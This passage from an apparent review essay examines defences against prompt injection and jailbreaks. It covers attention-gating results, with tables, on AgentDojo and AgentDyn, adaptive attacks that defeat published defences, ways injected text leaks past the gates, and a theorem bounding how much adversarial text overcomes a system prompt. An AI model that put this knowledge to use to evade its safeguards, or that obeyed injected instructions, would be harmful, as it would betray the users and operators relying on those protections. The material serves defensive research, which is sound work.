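If tested only on the fixed attacks, GPT-OSS-20B would have seemed perfectly safe without any defence. Adaptive attacks are therefore very important in judging a system prompt. A developer who tries twenty well-known jailbreaks on a directive and sees them all fail has learned little about what a determined attacker could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. The five DefensiveTokens, for example, did far worse against optimised attacks than against simple ones.

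The 10% figure may also be too low. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against Heads of Security itself succeeded only 3% of the time, probably because it had too few successes during training to learn much. An attacker with a better starting point might succeed more often. For comparison, the strongest attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 36% of the time.

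In a second test, the researchers assumed that the attacker had full access to the model's weights and gates. They had another AI model improve an existing attack over 50 rounds, aiming specifically at the gated version of GPT-OSS-20B. The attack still reached a 50% success rate, but on AgentDojo tasks it needed about 2.7 times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. On InjecAgent tasks, it needed 3.2 to 3.6 times as much.

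### What the gates cost

In most tests, the gated models remained about as capable as the originals. This matters because some of the gain in security would be worthless if the model could no longer use the data it retrieves. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B: MMLU-Pro, five examples in the prompt | 68.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
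| Llama-3.3-70B: MMLU-Pro, five examples in the prompt | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | 36.2 | 63.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDojo attack success rate | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDyn attack success rate | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

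SecAlign scored low on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because its training data contained only single exchanges. The Llama version often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Training the gates on similar data did not cause this error, presumably because 46,080 numbers that only redistribute attention are less able to produce it. However, the gated Llama model completed little more than half as many AgentDyn tasks as the original, so the method does not always preserve usefulness.

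### Heads that attend more to hostile text

Training shifted most attention heads towards trusted text, but it shifted a minority towards untrusted text. If the attention share measured control, the best defence would be to turn every head away from untrusted text.

Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately in GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to summarise emails, some of which contained injected instructions to send a message, and report any such instructions. With all the gates off, it obeyed 0.86% of the injected instructions and reported 11% of them.

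| Gates in use | Injections obeyed | Injections reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Only heads that shift towards trusted text | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| Only heads that shift towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.2% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

With only the minority of gates in use, the model attended more to the hostile text in those heads, yet it reported far more injections and obeyed fewer of them. Obedience rates were all so low that the differences between them deserve little weight, but the difference in reporting was large. These heads seem to help the model recognise an attack. With the full set of gates, the model reported injections less often than it did originally, which is a drawback if a user wants to know about them.

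The researchers also tried reducing attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head. The table shows this factor relative to the other text, and a task counts as completed only if the model finishes it under attack.

| GPT-OSS-20B | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform factor of 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
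| Uniform factor of 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Uniform factor of 0.04 | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned gates | 59.6% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 8.9% |

Uniform suppression does stop attacks if it is strong enough, so attention to hostile text has a causal role in their success. But it also stops the model from reading the data it needs. With a factor of 0.04, the model completed almost none of the AgentDyn tasks. The learned gates did better because they treat each head differently. (Shilov and colleagues also trained a more cautious set of gates, which completed 45.9% of AgentDyn tasks with an attack success rate of 3.9%.)

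### Where the trust labels come from

*Heads of Security* is the strongest evidence that controlling attention can make a model harder to attack, but it supports only part of the argument for a short directive. The gates depend on labels that software assigns before the model runs. Nothing an attacker writes on a web page can change its label, so the labels provide the unforgeable marker that a prompt's wording cannot. The formula doesn't include the system prompt's length or position, so the same gates would apply to "Guard growth and ease pain" and to a 35,000-token constitution.

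In the usual arrangement, the gates don't protect a system prompt from a hostile user. The system prompt and the user's messages have the same label, so the gates treat them alike. Labelling the user's messages as untrusted wouldn't solve this, because a chatbot has to follow most of what its users ask. The method suits cases where some text is purely data, such as a web page to summarise. Shilov and colleagues point out that the method doesn't determine which sources to trust, and that some tasks, such as installing software, require following outside instructions.

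Information can also get past the gates indirectly. If one head's gate for untrusted text is open, that head can copy part of an injection into a trusted token's vectors, and later heads will then read it as trusted. The measured results already include any such leakage, but it helps to explain why the gates make attacks harder instead of ruling them out. The method also needs ordinary softmax attention, so it doesn't work directly in linear-attention layers.

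Li similarly warns that a separate attention route to the system prompt is "not a hard security boundary" and shouldn't replace access control, which limits what the software lets the model do.

### A theoretical limit on opening prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough later prompt can overcome any opening prompt. They do not consider attention.

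They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the small initial weight of P₋. Text in the context changes these weights by the ordinary rules of probability. After a text s, the odds of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

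The proof assumes that the two components are distinguishable, meaning that each sentence typical of P₋ raises the log odds of the bad component over the good one by at least β on average. About ln(1/α)/β such sentences are then enough to make the two components equally likely. For example, if α is two in a billion and β is 5, the components are about equally likely after four sentences, and a fifth makes the bad one about 150 times as likely as the good one. Reducing α by training therefore increases the number of sentences an attacker needs only logarithmically.

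An opening prompt gives the good component a head start. For an opening prompt of L sentences, Wolf and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at most

(1/β)·[ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4] + (β′/β)·L + (σ/β)·√(L/δ) + 1

sentences to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Here β′ limits how much evidence for P₊ each sentence of the opening prompt can provide on average, and σ measures how much that evidence varies. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. With δ = 0.1, the two terms that contain L add up to about 2.6 sentences for an opening prompt of one sentence and 35 for one of twenty.

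In this theory, a longer opening prompt can force the attacker to write more, and a five-word directive offers very little protection. But the formula gives only an upper limit. It guarantees that a hostile text of this length exists, though a much shorter one might also work, so it doesn't prove that long prompts are safer. It also assumes that the opening prompt is typical text from P₊, so it doesn't cover a directive chosen for its unusual force.

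The researchers tested parts of the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences of text from this copy, and a standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theory also predicts that defending a model by generating n replies and choosing the best adds only ln(n)/β sentences to what an attacker must write, or about a third of a sentence for a thousand replies when β is 20. It predicts that an attacker must write more in total over a conversation than in a single message, because the model's own good replies count as evidence for P₊. This fits poorly with the experiments in which pressure over several turns overcame system prompts almost every time, unless the attackers made up the difference by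 writing more or adapting to each reply.

### How far the proof reaches

The most questionable assumption is that P₋ remains badly behaved after any text. Anyone can divide a distribution into a better and a worse part, but the worse part need not have this property. A model that always recovers, even after pages of hostile text, has no such component, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The assumption therefore contains much of the conclusion. Whether a given model has such a component is an empirical question, and the evidence from Llama 2 is limited to a 2023 model, two behaviours and an artificial stand-in for the component.

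Training against attacks may remove these components or only make them rarer, and a low failure rate isn't enough to tell which. Even a rate as low as GPT-6 Astra's is compatible with the theorem, which implies only that some successful prompt exists.

Wolf and colleagues also note limits to their result. It concerns a model with fixed weights that an attacker can influence only through text. A cap on the length of the user's message could in theory prevent the attack if it is shorter than the shortest text that works. They suggest controlling the model's internal state as it runs, which their analysis doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't cover restrictions on what an agent's software may do, because these can prevent harm even after the model has followed a hostile instruction.

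*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines a different limit, the most that any training method could improve a given base model, as judged by a given reward. Wolf and colleagues ask whether later text can undo what training achieved.
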